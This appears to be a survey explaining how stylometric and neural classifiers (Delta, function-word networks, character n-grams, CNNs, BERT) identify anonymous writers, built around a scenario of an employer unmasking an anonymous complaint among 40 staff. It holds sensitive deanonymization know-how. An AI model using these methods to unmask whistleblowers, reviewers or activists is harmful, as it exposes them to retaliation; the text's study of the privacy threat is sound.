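# Deep-learning authorship attribution as a threat to privacy: how CNN and BERT classifiers identify writers from their text

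## What it takes to identify a writer from text

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text from the text itself. The usual method is to compare the unsigned text with writing by known people, on the assumption that writers keep certain habits from one text to the next, such as how often they use "upon", where they put commas, and which words they shorten. Stylometry is the statistical measurement of these habits. In 1440, long before such statistics, Lorenzo Valla argued from the wording of the Donation of Constantine that the document, by which a Roman emperor had supposedly handed the Western Empire to the Church, was a forgery. Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022) named their collection of standard tests VALLA after him in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*. Researchers began using computers for attribution in the early 1960s,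 and in the past decade they have added neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. These include convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned pattern detectors along the text, and classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018.

Much of this work has ordinary purposes. *BertAA* (Fabien, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2020) mentions literary history, plagiarism and police investigations. Social media companies use similar tools to detect when a stranger has taken over an account. In criminal cases, according to *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021), an expert may help the police find the most plausible author of a threatening message and later have to explain the method to a jury.

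The same comparison works against people who have good reason to leave their names off. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, singles out whistleblowers, activists and journalists. Anonymous text has no name attached, while pseudonymous text has an invented one, such as a Reddit username. Because the same username may appear on hundreds of posts, its owner often leaves far more text to compare than the author of a single unsigned letter. Linking either kind of text to a person is called deanonymization. Complaints about employers are a typical target. According to *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), anonymous reports of bad experiences at a company are common on Reddit, and other users often vote them to the top of the thread. Anonymous peer reviewers are exposed too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026)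 got a language model to name the reviewer for more than half of some 15,000 unpublished reviews.

Sousa and Kern (2022), in *How to Keep Text Private?*, define privacy as the ability to control how much of one's personal matters one reveals. Attribution by style takes that control away, since a writer who has removed every personal detail may still be recognizable. Wang points out that disposable email addresses and virtual private networks don't help either, because they protect the channel and stylometry needs only the text of the message.

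### One complaint and forty employees

Suppose an unsigned complaint of about 500 words, criticizing the managers of a company with 40 employees, appears on a website where staff rate their employers. The website will not name the poster, but the company has years of email from all 40 people on its own server.

Employers have already tried to identify anonymous writers. Machine Zone, a mobile game company in Silicon Valley, sued the unknown author of a critical Glassdoor review and tried to force the website to identify the person. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to do so, but an appeal court reversed the order. Wang, who describes the case, thinks the reviewer was lucky that the company did not try linguistic analysis. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter (Morrison, 2018, *Barclays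 boss Jes Staley fined over £600,000*). According to the Bank of England, some of the letter's allegations concerned Staley. At a hospital in Suffolk, bosses allegedly asked staff for fingerprints and handwriting samples after somebody wrote anonymously to a patient's widower (Webber, 2020, *Hospital bosses asked for fingerprints to identify whistleblower*). Staff who refuse to give a fingerprint still cannot withdraw emails already on the company's server.

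The company could use a program for two different tasks. In authorship attribution, the program identifies which of the 40 employees wrote the complaint. These employees are the candidate authors, and the program has known writings from each. In authorship verification, it decides whether two texts have the same author, for instance whether the person who wrote Employee 17's emails also wrote the complaint. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) gives the standard formal definitions. Given a text *t* and candidates *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, each with a set of known texts, attribution returns the most likely candidate. Verification uses the known texts of one author *a* to decide whether *a* wrote *t*.

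Attribution is closed-set when the true author is certain to be among the candidates, and open-set when the author may be missing and the method has to detect this. A contractor who left in March, or an employee's husband, could have written the complaint, but companies will be tempted to treat their staff list as a closed set. A closed-set program will name one of the 40 regardless. *Same or Different?* (2023) cautions that when the author may be missing from the list, the program's answer only identifies the most likely person on it. Wang describes some remedies, such as training the program to answer "none of the alternatives", letting it abstain when its confidence is low, or replacing the single choice among 40 with 40 separate verifications. All of these can produce errors, and the difficulty grows with the number of candidates. In *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying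 Victorian Periodicals*, Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019) found that a simple classifier was nearly perfect on Victorian texts in a closed set, but that a large open pool required a more robust method.

### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs the unsigned text, a list of candidates and signed samples of each candidate's writing. For English, Wang estimates that this takes several thousand words of samples per candidate and an unsigned text of at least several hundred words. An employer can easily collect enough samples. Fabien and colleagues used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages they kept averaged 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so fifty such emails come to about 7,500 tokens. The 500-word complaint is also long enough, though not by much.

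Wang's other conditions are harder to meet. The text should have one author, and nobody else should have edited it heavily. A complaint that two colleagues drafted together, or that a union lawyer reworked, doesn't meet these conditions. The text should also resemble the samples in genre, formality and even how the writer typed it. Emails to suppliers are a poor match for an angry review typed on a phone.

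In 2026 researchers showed that some of these requirements can be relaxed. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, linked pseudonymous accounts to people by having language models extract identifying details from ordinary posts and then search for matching profiles. Desai and colleagues needed neither a candidate list nor samples, but their approach depends on the model's training data containing a lot of the person's writing. Most of the 40 employees have probably published very little, so the mail archive is still more useful for identifying them.

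### Training and testing a classifier

A text classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. In the company's case the labels are the 40 names. Suppose its consultant collects 200 emails from each employee, 8,000 in all, and marks each one with its sender. The program turns every email into numbers, either by counting features according to a fixed rule or by letting a neural network learn which features to use. From these numbers it computes one score *z* per employee. In most neural classifiers a function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

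$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{40} e^{z_j}}$$

If one employee scores 2 and the other 39 all score 0, the first employee's probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 39), or about 16%. That is more than seven times anyone else's probability, but the other 39 together still have 84%.

At first the scores are useless because the program's internal numbers, its parameters, are arbitrary or come from some other task. During training, the program computes a loss for each labeled email, which measures how wrong it was, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over all the training emails. Fabien and colleagues use a common loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true sender. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 2.5% gives a loss of 3.69. The total loss therefore falls most when the program corrects emails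 on which it gave the true sender almost no chance.

A program with enough parameters can memorize its training emails, so success on them is little evidence that it can identify the writers of new ones. Researchers therefore hold some texts back for testing. Fabien and colleagues held back 20%, keeping each author's share the same in both parts. For the company, that means training on 160 emails per person and testing on the other 40, which gives 1,600 test emails in total. Accuracy is the share of those 1,600 for which the program gives the true sender the highest probability.

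The held-back emails also have to be a fair test of whether the classifier recognizes style. About 13% of the Enron emails contained the sender's name, in a signature or a forwarded header. Fabien and colleagues removed them because a classifier could use the name to identify the sender without learning anything about style. Subject matter can also give away the writer, though less obviously. If only the accountant writes about invoices, a classifier can identify the accountant by the word "invoice", but this fails when the accountant writes about something else. Researchers therefore distinguish same-topic tests from cross-topic tests, in which the texts to be identified are on different subjects from the training texts. Altakrori and colleagues consider cross-topic tests more realistic and note that well-known methods do drastically worse on them. Identifying an employee from a complaint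 about management is very likely a cross-topic case.

Wang simulated the Machine Zone scenario with 17 authors, roughly 6,500 words from each, and one held-back sample in place of the anonymous review. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of function words (common grammatical words such as "is" and "that") ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. This was a single trial, and the held-back sample came from the same body of earlier writing as the training texts, which made it easier to attribute than a web review compared with office email. Such a result would give a company a lead, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

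### Accuracy and what it hides

A random guess is right 2% of the time among 50 authors and 2.5% of the time among 40 employees. A classifier's accuracy means little without this baseline. An accuracy of 30% is fifteen times better than chance among 50 authors, but worse than chance between two.

A classifier can also score well without learning anything if some authors wrote far more of the test data than others. Suppose the office manager sent half of the test emails. A program that always answers "the office manager" is then 50% accurate. Macro-accuracy guards against this by computing accuracy for each author separately and then averaging. The program gets 100% for one employee and 0% for the other 39, so its macro-accuracy is 2.5%, the same as guessing. Tyo and colleagues adopted macro-accuracy for attribution so that a few prolific authors would not determine the result. On blog posts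 by ten authors, Fabien and colleagues found that their BERT classifier had good overall accuracy but never recognized certain bloggers, because it assigned nearly everything to the others.

An attacker can leave a text unattributed when the classifier is unsure. Suppose a company has gathered 100 unsigned messages from a suggestion box, and its program offers a name only when the top probability passes some threshold. It offers 50 names, and 45 are right. Precision, the share of identifications that are right, is 90%. Recall, the share of all messages whose writers are correctly identified, is 45%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. In their best result, Lermen and colleagues reached 68% recall at 90% precision, where the best method without a language model had a recall near zero. Out of 1,000 pseudonymous users, that would mean 680 correct identifications,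 about 75 wrong ones and some 245 people left unnamed. If the attacker is an employer, each wrong identification blames someone for another person's words.

Verification has its own measure, AUC, which is the probability that the program scores a random pair of texts by one author higher than a random pair by two different authors. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1. When there are thousands of candidates, researchers now often treat attribution as a search that ranks them all by similarity to the unsigned text, a shift that *AuthBench* (2026) describes. They then report Recall@K, the share of searches in which the true author appears among the first K results.

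### The texts researchers test on

Most of the evidence on CNN and BERT classifiers comes from a few public collections. The table lists their sizes after cleaning, which Fabien and colleagues did for Enron and Tyo and colleagues did for the rest. The last column is the average number of words per author.

| Collection | Kind of text | Authors | Texts | Average length | Words per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
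| Enron | work email | about 160 | 130,000 | 150 tokens | about 120,000 tokens |
| IMDb62 | film reviews | 62 | 62,000 | 349 words | 348,000 |
| Blog Authorship Corpus, all | blog posts | about 14,000 | 520,000 | 233 words | 8,600 |
| Blog Authorship Corpus, top 50 | blog posts | 50 | 66,000 | 122 words | 162,000 |
| CCAT50 | news | 50 | 5,000 | 506 words | 50,000 |
| Guardian | newspaper opinion | 13 | 444 | 1,052 words | 36,000 |
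| CMCC | six genres by students | 21 | 756 | 601 words | 22,000 |

The Enron emails are the closest match to the invented company. According to the Library of Congress record for the *Enron email dataset* (2015), the US energy regulator put the messages online during its investigation of the firm, and the distributors later deleted some at the request of affected employees. Published counts differ. *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) started from 619,446 messages by 158 users, while Fabien and colleagues started from 517,401 and kept a quarter.

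The blog collection has a similar problem. It contains 681,288 posts from August 2004 by 19,320 bloggers, with each blogger's self-reported age and gender, according to Bar-Ilan University's page *The Blog Authorship Corpus*. Tyo and colleagues found about 160,000 exact duplicates among the posts. Their BERT classifier's macro-accuracy on the 50-author version rose from 64.3% to 74.95% when the duplicates were removed, a larger gap than many of those between rival methods. Results on the corpus are therefore comparable only if the teams prepared it in the same way.

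CCAT50 is a set of Reuters stories by 50 journalists. Its compilers chose only stories on corporate and industrial subjects, so that programs would get less help from topic, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for *Reuter_50_50* (2011). IMDb62 has no such restriction on topic. It also includes 1,000 reviews from each reviewer, about fifty times as much text as the 6,500 words per person in Wang's trial. High scores on IMDb62 are therefore weak evidence that a program can identify an author from a small amount of text.

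In all of these collections, the researchers know who wrote each text and hide it from the program. The writers were not trying to conceal themselves, and the true author is normally on the list. With the Guardian and CMCC sets, researchers can test a program under different conditions from those it was trained on. The Guardian articles cover four topics: politics, society, the UK and the world. Altakrori and colleagues found misfiled pieces and leftover web code in the commonly used version and built a cleaner one of 508 articles. For CMCC, described in *Creating and Using a Correlated Corpus to Glean Communicative Commonalities* (Goldstein-Stewart, Goodwin and colleagues, 2008), the same college students gave their opinions on six set topics by email, blog, chat, essay, interview and discussion. A researcher can train a program on the students' emails and test it on their blog posts, which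 is roughly what the company would have to do to match emails on its mail server to posts on the review website.

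## Counting function words and character sequences

Researchers usually judge a neural classifier against older programs, which count features by a fixed rule and compare the counts. The best-known early use of such counting was on a group of American political essays.

### The disputed Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays under the name "Publius", urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Lists that later appeared in Hamilton's and Madison's names gave different authors for twelve of the essays, and historians argued over them for more than a century. The two men wrote in a similar ornate style. In the undisputed essays, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

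Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words instead. They wanted words whose frequency depends on the writer, not the subject. "War" was unsuitable because any author uses it more in an essay about the army than in one about voting. The best single word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. They kept 30 of 165 possible words. Many were common function words such as "to", "of", "by" and "there", and others were rarer words that one man favored, such as Madison's "whilst" and Hamilton's "enough".

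They combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of new data. In terms of odds it reads:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \frac{P(\text{count} \mid \text{Hamilton})}{P(\text{count} \mid \text{Madison})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, one needs the probability that each man would use a word a given number of times. The simplest model for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If an author uses a word μ times per thousand words, the probability of finding it *x* times in a text of *w* thousand words is

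$$P(x) = \frac{(w\mu)^x e^{-w\mu}}{x!}$$

Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with "also", at simplified rates of 0.25 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would use it 0.5 times on average and Madison once. The probability of it appearing exactly four times is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, which is about 10 times as high. A reader who began with even odds should now favor Madison by about 10 to 1, but one who began 999 to 1 in favor of Hamilton should still favor him by about 100 to 1.

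The absence of a word can also help identify a writer. Hamilton used "upon" about six times per 2,000 words on average, and Madison about once per 6,000. The Poisson probability that a 2,000-word text contains no "upon" is 0.25% if Hamilton wrote it and 72% if Madison did, so the word's absence favors Madison by nearly 290 to 1.

Mosteller and Wallace multiplied the likelihood ratios for all 30 words, so that many weak clues could combine into strong evidence. Multiplying is strictly correct only if a writer's use of each word is independent of the others. Nerbonne (2007) points out in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, his introduction to a reissue of their book, that this is generally false of language. Programs that assume independence anyway are called Naive Bayes classifiers. Mosteller and Wallace suggested reducing their odds by about 9% to allow for the dependence between words. The Poisson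 model was a bigger problem, because writers vary their use of a word from essay to essay more than it allows. Mosteller and Wallace therefore preferred the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate itself vary. For one of Hamilton's essays, the choice between the two models changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays. The deflated odds were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, followed by No. 56, at 800 to 1. They warned against taking very long odds at face value, because the model leaves out possibilities such as a calculation error or one man heavily revising the other's draft. No. 55 has remained doubtful. A simpler method in the same study, a weighted sum of word rates, put it slightly on Hamilton's side. In *Question on sample size*, a mailing-list thread started by Evans (2018), the stylometry researcher David Hoover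 remarked that in his own tests No. 55 "almost always goes to Hamilton".

### Burrows's Delta

The Federalist method compared two authors and needed elaborate statistics. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows introduced a measure called Delta, which is simple enough for a spreadsheet and works with any number of candidates. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, set out the procedure. The program lists the most frequent words in the whole collection and finds how often each one occurs in each text. It then converts every frequency *f* into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the collection's mean for that word:

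$$z_i(D) = \frac{f_i(D) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *D* is a text, μᵢ is the mean frequency of word *i* and σᵢ is its standard deviation. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of the unsigned text *D* and those of a candidate's writing *A*, over *n* words:

$$\Delta(D, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(D) - z_i(A) \right|$$

The program selects the candidate with the smallest Delta. Suppose the company applies this method to the complaint, using only three function words and two candidates, Employees 17 and 23. The invented figures below are occurrences per thousand words.

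| Word | Mean of all 40 staff | Standard deviation | Complaint | Employee 17 | Employee 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50 | 8 | 42 | 46 | 44 |
| "to" | 30 | 4 | 34 | 33 | 28 |
| "but" | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

For "the", the complaint's z-score is (42 − 50) / 8 = −1. The other z-scores follow in the same way.

| Word | Complaint | Employee 17 | Employee 23 | Gap to 17 | Gap to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
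| "the" | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "to" | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| "but" | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Delta** | | | | **0.42** | **1.25** |

Employee 23 is closer on "the", but Employee 17 is much closer on the other two words and has the smaller Delta. The z-scores keep very common words from outweighing the rest. A gap of four occurrences per thousand is two standard deviations for "but" and only half of one for "the". Stein and Argamon note that the collection's mean cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another, so the collection contributes only the standard deviation. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), Evert, Proisl and colleagues tested the choice of words, the scaling and the distance formula separately. According to Wang's survey, *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026), the scaling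 was decisive.

Wang reports that most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words, which include many ordinary nouns and verbs.

Like any closed-set method, Delta always selects one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the text. The Computational Stylistics Group, which develops such methods, describes a test on *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in which its author, Oscar Wilde, was deliberately left out of the candidates. Standard Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first. To check a result like this, the group repeats the comparison 1,000 times with a different number of frequent words each time and sees whether the ranking holds. For *Dorian Gray* it did not. John Galsworthy received 54% of the probability, Hardy 35% and Charlotte Brontë 11%. Such a split is a sign that the real author may not be among the candidates.

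### Function word adjacency networks

Delta ignores word order. Two employees could use "but" and "the" equally often, even if only one of them habitually writes "but the". Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014), in *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, record which function words tend to follow which. For each function word, they look for others later in the same sentence. One in the next position adds 1 to the link between the two words, one in the position after that adds 0.8, the next 0.64, and so on up to a fixed distance.

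They demonstrate this on a proverb that begins "A swarm in May is worth a load of hay". In this line, "in" comes two words after the first "a" and "of" comes two words after the second, so each pair gains 0.8. The proverb's other two lines also contain "a swarm in", so the link from "a" to "in" reaches 2.4 over the whole text, while the link from "a" to "of" stays at 0.8. The program divides each by their total, 3.2, which gives "in" 75% of the weight leaving "a" and "of" 25%. Doing this for every function word produces a table of probabilities called a Markov chain. The program builds one table for each candidate from their known writings and another for the unsigned text.

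To compare two tables the program calculates their relative entropy:

$$H(P, Q) = \sum_{i,j} \pi(i)\, P(i,j) \log \frac{P(i,j)}{Q(i,j)}$$

*P* is the table for the unsigned text and *Q* the table for a candidate. *P(i, j)* is the share of the weight leaving word *i* that goes to word *j*, and π(*i*) is the share of time a long walk through *P* spends at word *i*. The result is zero when the tables are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose that after "a" one candidate has "in" 60% of the time and "of" 40%, and another has 30% and 70%. The proverb has 75% and 25%, so with natural logarithms the row for "a" gives 0.05 for the first candidate and 0.43 for the second. The program weights each row by π, adds them up and picks the candidate with the lowest total. If a pair of words never occurs in a candidate's writing, the formula gives infinity, so Segarra and colleagues skip such pairs.

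They tested the method on 21 nineteenth-century novelists, using 100,000 words of known writing per author and unsigned passages of 10,000 words. With ten candidates, the networks were wrong 8.3% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the best method that used only function word frequencies. A vote between the networks and the two best frequency methods cut the error rate to 6.0%, which suggests that order and frequency carry partly different information. Wang cautions that the rival methods did not use the same word lists, so word order may not explain the whole gain. He also cites Barber's 2020 audit of the method's use on English Renaissance plays, where enforcing the method's own decision rule lowered its success rate from 93.6% to 72.3%.

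### Character n-grams with a linear classifier

A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. With an underscore for each space, "organise" contains the trigrams "_or", "org", "rga", "gan", "ani", "nis", "ise" and "se_". The American spelling "organize" shares the first five and differs in the last three. A program can list thousands of trigrams from the employees' emails and record the frequency, *x*, of each one in every message.

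A linear classifier then gives each trigram a weight for each employee and adds up the results:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\, x_i$$

The score of employee *k* is a constant *b* plus the weighted sum of the frequencies. The program sets the weights during training. If only Employee 17 uses British spelling, "ise" receives a positive weight for that employee and a negative or small one for the rest. The support vector machine, a popular linear classifier, chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between one author's texts and everyone else's. Since each weight belongs to a visible string of characters, an analyst can look up which strings produced an answer.

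Trigrams capture many features that function words miss, including punctuation, spelling, emoticons, abbreviations such as "cuz", and word endings such as "-ing", which reflect a preference for certain tenses. Wang describes a 2007 study in which Grieve compared 39 kinds of measurement on the writing of 40 newspaper columnists. Adding punctuation to a list of common words raised accuracy from 45% to 61%, and character pairs and trigrams were the most successful single type of measurement.

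Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, notes that any text contains more character n-grams than words, so their frequencies are based on more observations. A 500-word complaint has nearly 3,000 character trigrams but perhaps 250 function words. Misspellings do little harm. When the Computational Stylistics Group replaced random letters in English novels, attribution by four-character sequences began to suffer only once about 40% of the letters were wrong.

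One drawback is that trigrams also pick up the subject of a text. "Inv" and "voi" can identify the accountant by the word "invoice". In a 2015 study summarized by Wang, Sapkota and colleagues divided trigrams into ten types and tested each separately. On the CCAT50 news stories, where training and test texts cover the same subjects, trigrams from the middle of words were among the best, with 61% accuracy, and those with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst, with 12%. On Guardian articles about a new topic, the trigrams with punctuation in the middle came first, with 46%. Discarding every trigram that spans a word or falls inside one left cross-topic accuracy unchanged or slightly better. In a 2020 experiment on fan fiction, Bischoff and colleagues gave each author a different fictional world in the test from the one in training, and the trigram classifier's accuracy fell from 100%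 to 44.6%.

### Do function words reveal habit or topic?

Kestemont sets out four arguments for using function words to identify authors. All writers in a language have to use them, so they give a common basis for comparing any two texts. They are also frequent, as fewer than 0.04% of the words in our vocabulary make up more than half of those we speak. Writers need words like "the" whatever their subject. Finally, people seem to choose function words without much thought, which would explain why these habits persist and why imitators, who tend to copy a writer's striking words, fail to reproduce the habits.

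Experiments partly support the claim that function words can identify writers regardless of subject matter. Baayen and colleagues (2002, as Wang reports) had eight Dutch literature students each write nine texts in three genres. Everyone wrote on the same topics, so subject matter could not distinguish them. Using 60 function words, a program chose correctly between two students 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it chose correctly 88.1% of the time.

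The Federalist study contains similar evidence. For their simpler method, Mosteller and Wallace chose words and weights using half of the essays of known authorship, then applied them to the other half. Scores based on "upon" put the two authors 3.3 standard deviations apart on the first half and 3.8 on the second. For a group of more meaningful words, including "vigor", "voice" and "language", the gap shrank from 2.7 to 0.9, because these topic-related words had separated the authors mainly by accident.

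Still, function words aren't free of topic. Mikros and Argiri (2007, again in Wang's account) studied two Greek journalists who wrote about both politics and culture, and found that topic significantly affected the use of four of ten common function words. With only 22 measures that they had checked for neutrality, a program could no longer tell politics from culture but still told the journalists apart 93% of the time. An analyst can therefore remove much of the influence of topic, but only by testing each word. Mosteller and Wallace also concluded that each word needs testing, and singled out pronouns and auxiliary verbs as dangerous. Many later researchers delete personal pronouns.

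Genre is harder to remove. Segarra and colleagues found that their networks, built only from function words, sorted 20 Shakespeare extracts into comedies and histories without error. His comedies were closer to the plays of George Chapman, who mostly wrote comedies, than to those of Christopher Marlowe, who wrote none. But Shakespeare's comedies and histories were closer to each other than to either rival's plays, so author mattered more than genre. An angry review and a polite email to a supplier probably differ at least as much as a comedy and a history.

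The claim that writers choose function words unconsciously has the weakest support. Kestemont mentions an experiment in which people asked to count the letter "f" in a sentence tend to overlook the ones in "of". The experiment tested readers, as he points out, and writers may be more attentive.

### How much text the counts need

The most serious limit on counted features is that frequencies estimated from short texts are unreliable. "Upon" was nearly decisive in a 2,000-word essay, but in a 500-word text Hamilton would use it 1.5 times on average and not at all 22% of the time, so its absence favors Madison by only about 4 to 1.

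Delta has the same weakness. In the invented example, the complaint contained "but" four times in 500 words. If the poster had written "though" in two of those places, the Delta for Employee 17 would rise to 0.75, the Delta for Employee 23 would fall to 0.58, and the program would attribute the complaint to the wrong person. Under the Poisson model, a writer who averages four uses of "but" in 500 words will use it twice or less about a quarter of the time. Using hundreds of words reduces the effect of this chance variation but doesn't remove it, because most of those words are rarer than "but".

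Eder (2015), in *Does size matter?*, looked for the shortest sample that gives stable results. He ran Delta on samples of many lengths, each made of words drawn at random from novels. He put the minimum at about 5,000 words for English, German, Polish and Hungarian novels, and at 2,500 for Latin prose. With samples of 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions for English novels were wrong. His later work weakened the rule. According to the Computational Stylistics Group, 1,500 words are enough for some authors and 20,000 too few for others. Hoover, in the same mailing-list post, reported good results with texts of 500 words and even fewer.

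The amount of known writing also affects accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of Segarra and colleagues' adjacency networks with ten candidates, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Known writing per author | 1,000-word text | 5,000-word text | 25,000-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 25% | 41% | 44% |
| 20,000 words | 43% | 68% | 85% |
| 100,000 words | 58% | 84% | 94% |

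The company's 200 emails per person come to roughly 30,000 tokens, which would put it near the middle row of the table. But the complaint is half as long as the shortest text in the table, and there are 40 candidates instead of ten. Attribution based on function words alone would probably identify the wrong employee more often than the right one.

Character sequences and very large samples can make up for some of this. In 2017 tests that Wang cites, a program that combined character n-grams, word n-grams and recurring phrase patterns identified which of 50 people had written a single tweet 50.7% of the time when it had 50 known tweets from each person, and 71.2% of the time when it had 1,000. These tests compared tweets with other tweets, which is easier than matching emails with a web review.

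## Convolutional networks over words and characters

A CNN learns during training which runs of characters or words separate the candidates, whereas a program that counts features can use only those someone chose. CNNs became popular for image recognition after 2012, and language researchers then adopted them. Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2016), in *Character-level and Multi-channel Convolutional Neural Networks for Large-scale Authorship Attribution*, tested them on emails, reviews, blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. They expected CNNs to suit the task because these networks handle raw signals such as characters well, cope with many classes and classify quickly. Their networks are now dated, but later CNNs for attribution follow nearly the same steps.

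### From characters to a name

Ruder and colleagues used an alphabet of 98 characters, which distinguishes capital from lowercase letters and treats all digits as the same character. Because the network takes numbers as input, each character becomes a one-hot vector, a list of 98 numbers with a 1 in that character's place and 0s everywhere else.

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides along the text and produces one number at each position. If it covers *h* characters, its result at position *i* is

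$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

Here *x* with its subscript is the *h* characters starting at position *i*, *w* is the filter's weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching input number and adding the products. Since a one-hot vector contains a single 1, this is the same as adding one weight per character. The function *f*, called ReLU, turns negative results into 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

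An invented filter covers three characters. Its weights are 0.9 for "i" in the first place, 0.8 for "s" and −0.7 for "z" in the second, and 0.6 for "e" in the third. All its other weights are 0, and *b* is −1. The phrase "please organise" has 15 characters, so the filter fits at 13 positions.

| Characters covered | Sum of weights | After adding *b* | Result *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ple" | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
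| "ase" | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "ise" | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| the ten others | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Max-over-time pooling then keeps only the largest result, 1.3. If the writer had typed "please organize", the last three characters would give 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The largest result would then be 0.4, from "please". The filter therefore separates the two spellings. But it also gives 1.3 for "otherwise", which Americans spell the same way, so three characters are too few. Ruder and colleagues used filters that cover six, seven and eight characters, enough to take in "ganise" and the space after it.

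Pooling produces one number per filter however long the text is, so the same network can process a tweet or a 500-word complaint. But as Rhodes (2015) notes in *Author Attribution with CNN's*, a student project at Stanford, pooling discards the order of the matches and how often they occur. An email that contains "organise" five times gets the same 1.3 as an email that contains it once. A CNN depends mainly on whether a pattern appears at all, unlike Delta and the Federalist study, which depend on how often a writer uses a word.

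Ruder and colleagues used 100 filters of each width, so each text became 300 numbers. A final layer gives each number a weight for each candidate, as the linear classifier does with trigram frequencies, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The filters' weights start random, and training adjusts them together with the final layer's weights. If only Employee 17 writes "organise", training will tend to produce a filter that detects the word and a large weight connecting that filter to Employee 17.

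For the company's 40 employees, the final layer would have about 12,000 weights and the filters about 206,000, so adding candidates enlarges the network only slightly. Ruder and colleagues could train a network in a few hours on a graphics processor, and it then classified new texts almost instantly, while two of the older methods needed hours or days.

### Words, characters or both

A network can also take whole words as input. Ruder and colleagues represented each word by an embedding of 300 numbers from GloVe, a published set computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so a filter that gives a high result for "sorry for the delay" will probably also do so for "apologies for the delay". This helps the network recognize what a text is about, but it can make a writer's preference between synonyms harder to detect, and that preference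 may be what identifies the writer.

Training can partly correct this by adjusting the embeddings along with the filters. Rhodes tested the effect on sentences from eight books about nineteenth-century Canada by six authors. Accuracy was 72.67% with fixed embeddings and 76.38% with adjustable ones.

Ruder and colleagues built networks on words alone, on characters alone and on both. In the combined network, each filter processes the words and the characters separately and adds the two results. The two inputs must have the same shape, so characters also get 300-number embeddings, and the program pads the list of words to the length of the list of characters. This pairs words with characters arbitrarily. For example, an email's twentieth word is paired with the email's twentieth character, which probably belongs to the third or fourth word.

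They compared these networks with four older methods. The strongest of the four was SCAP, which lists the most frequent character n-grams in each candidate's combined known texts and picks the candidate whose list overlaps most with the unsigned text's. The others were a support vector machine on word stems, a method that compares texts repeatedly using random subsets of n-grams, and one that compares the topics people write about.

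Two of the collections were new. One had about a million tweets by 4,391 celebrities and other influential users, and the other had two million comments by the most prolific users of Reddit's gaming forum. The median tweet had 19 tokens and the median comment had 31. The researchers took the authors with the most texts from each collection and held back a random 10% of the texts for testing.

They measured F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

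$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They used micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions for all authors before applying the formula. When a program names exactly one author for every text, this equals ordinary accuracy, so authors with more texts influence the score more. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Texts | Authors | Best older method | Word CNN | Character CNN | Word and character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
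| Enron emails | 10 | 83.1 (SCAP) | 89.7 | 93.1 | 90.3 |
| Enron emails | 50 | 72.9 (word stems) | 82.5 | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Film reviews | 62 | 94.8 (SCAP) | 84.3 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
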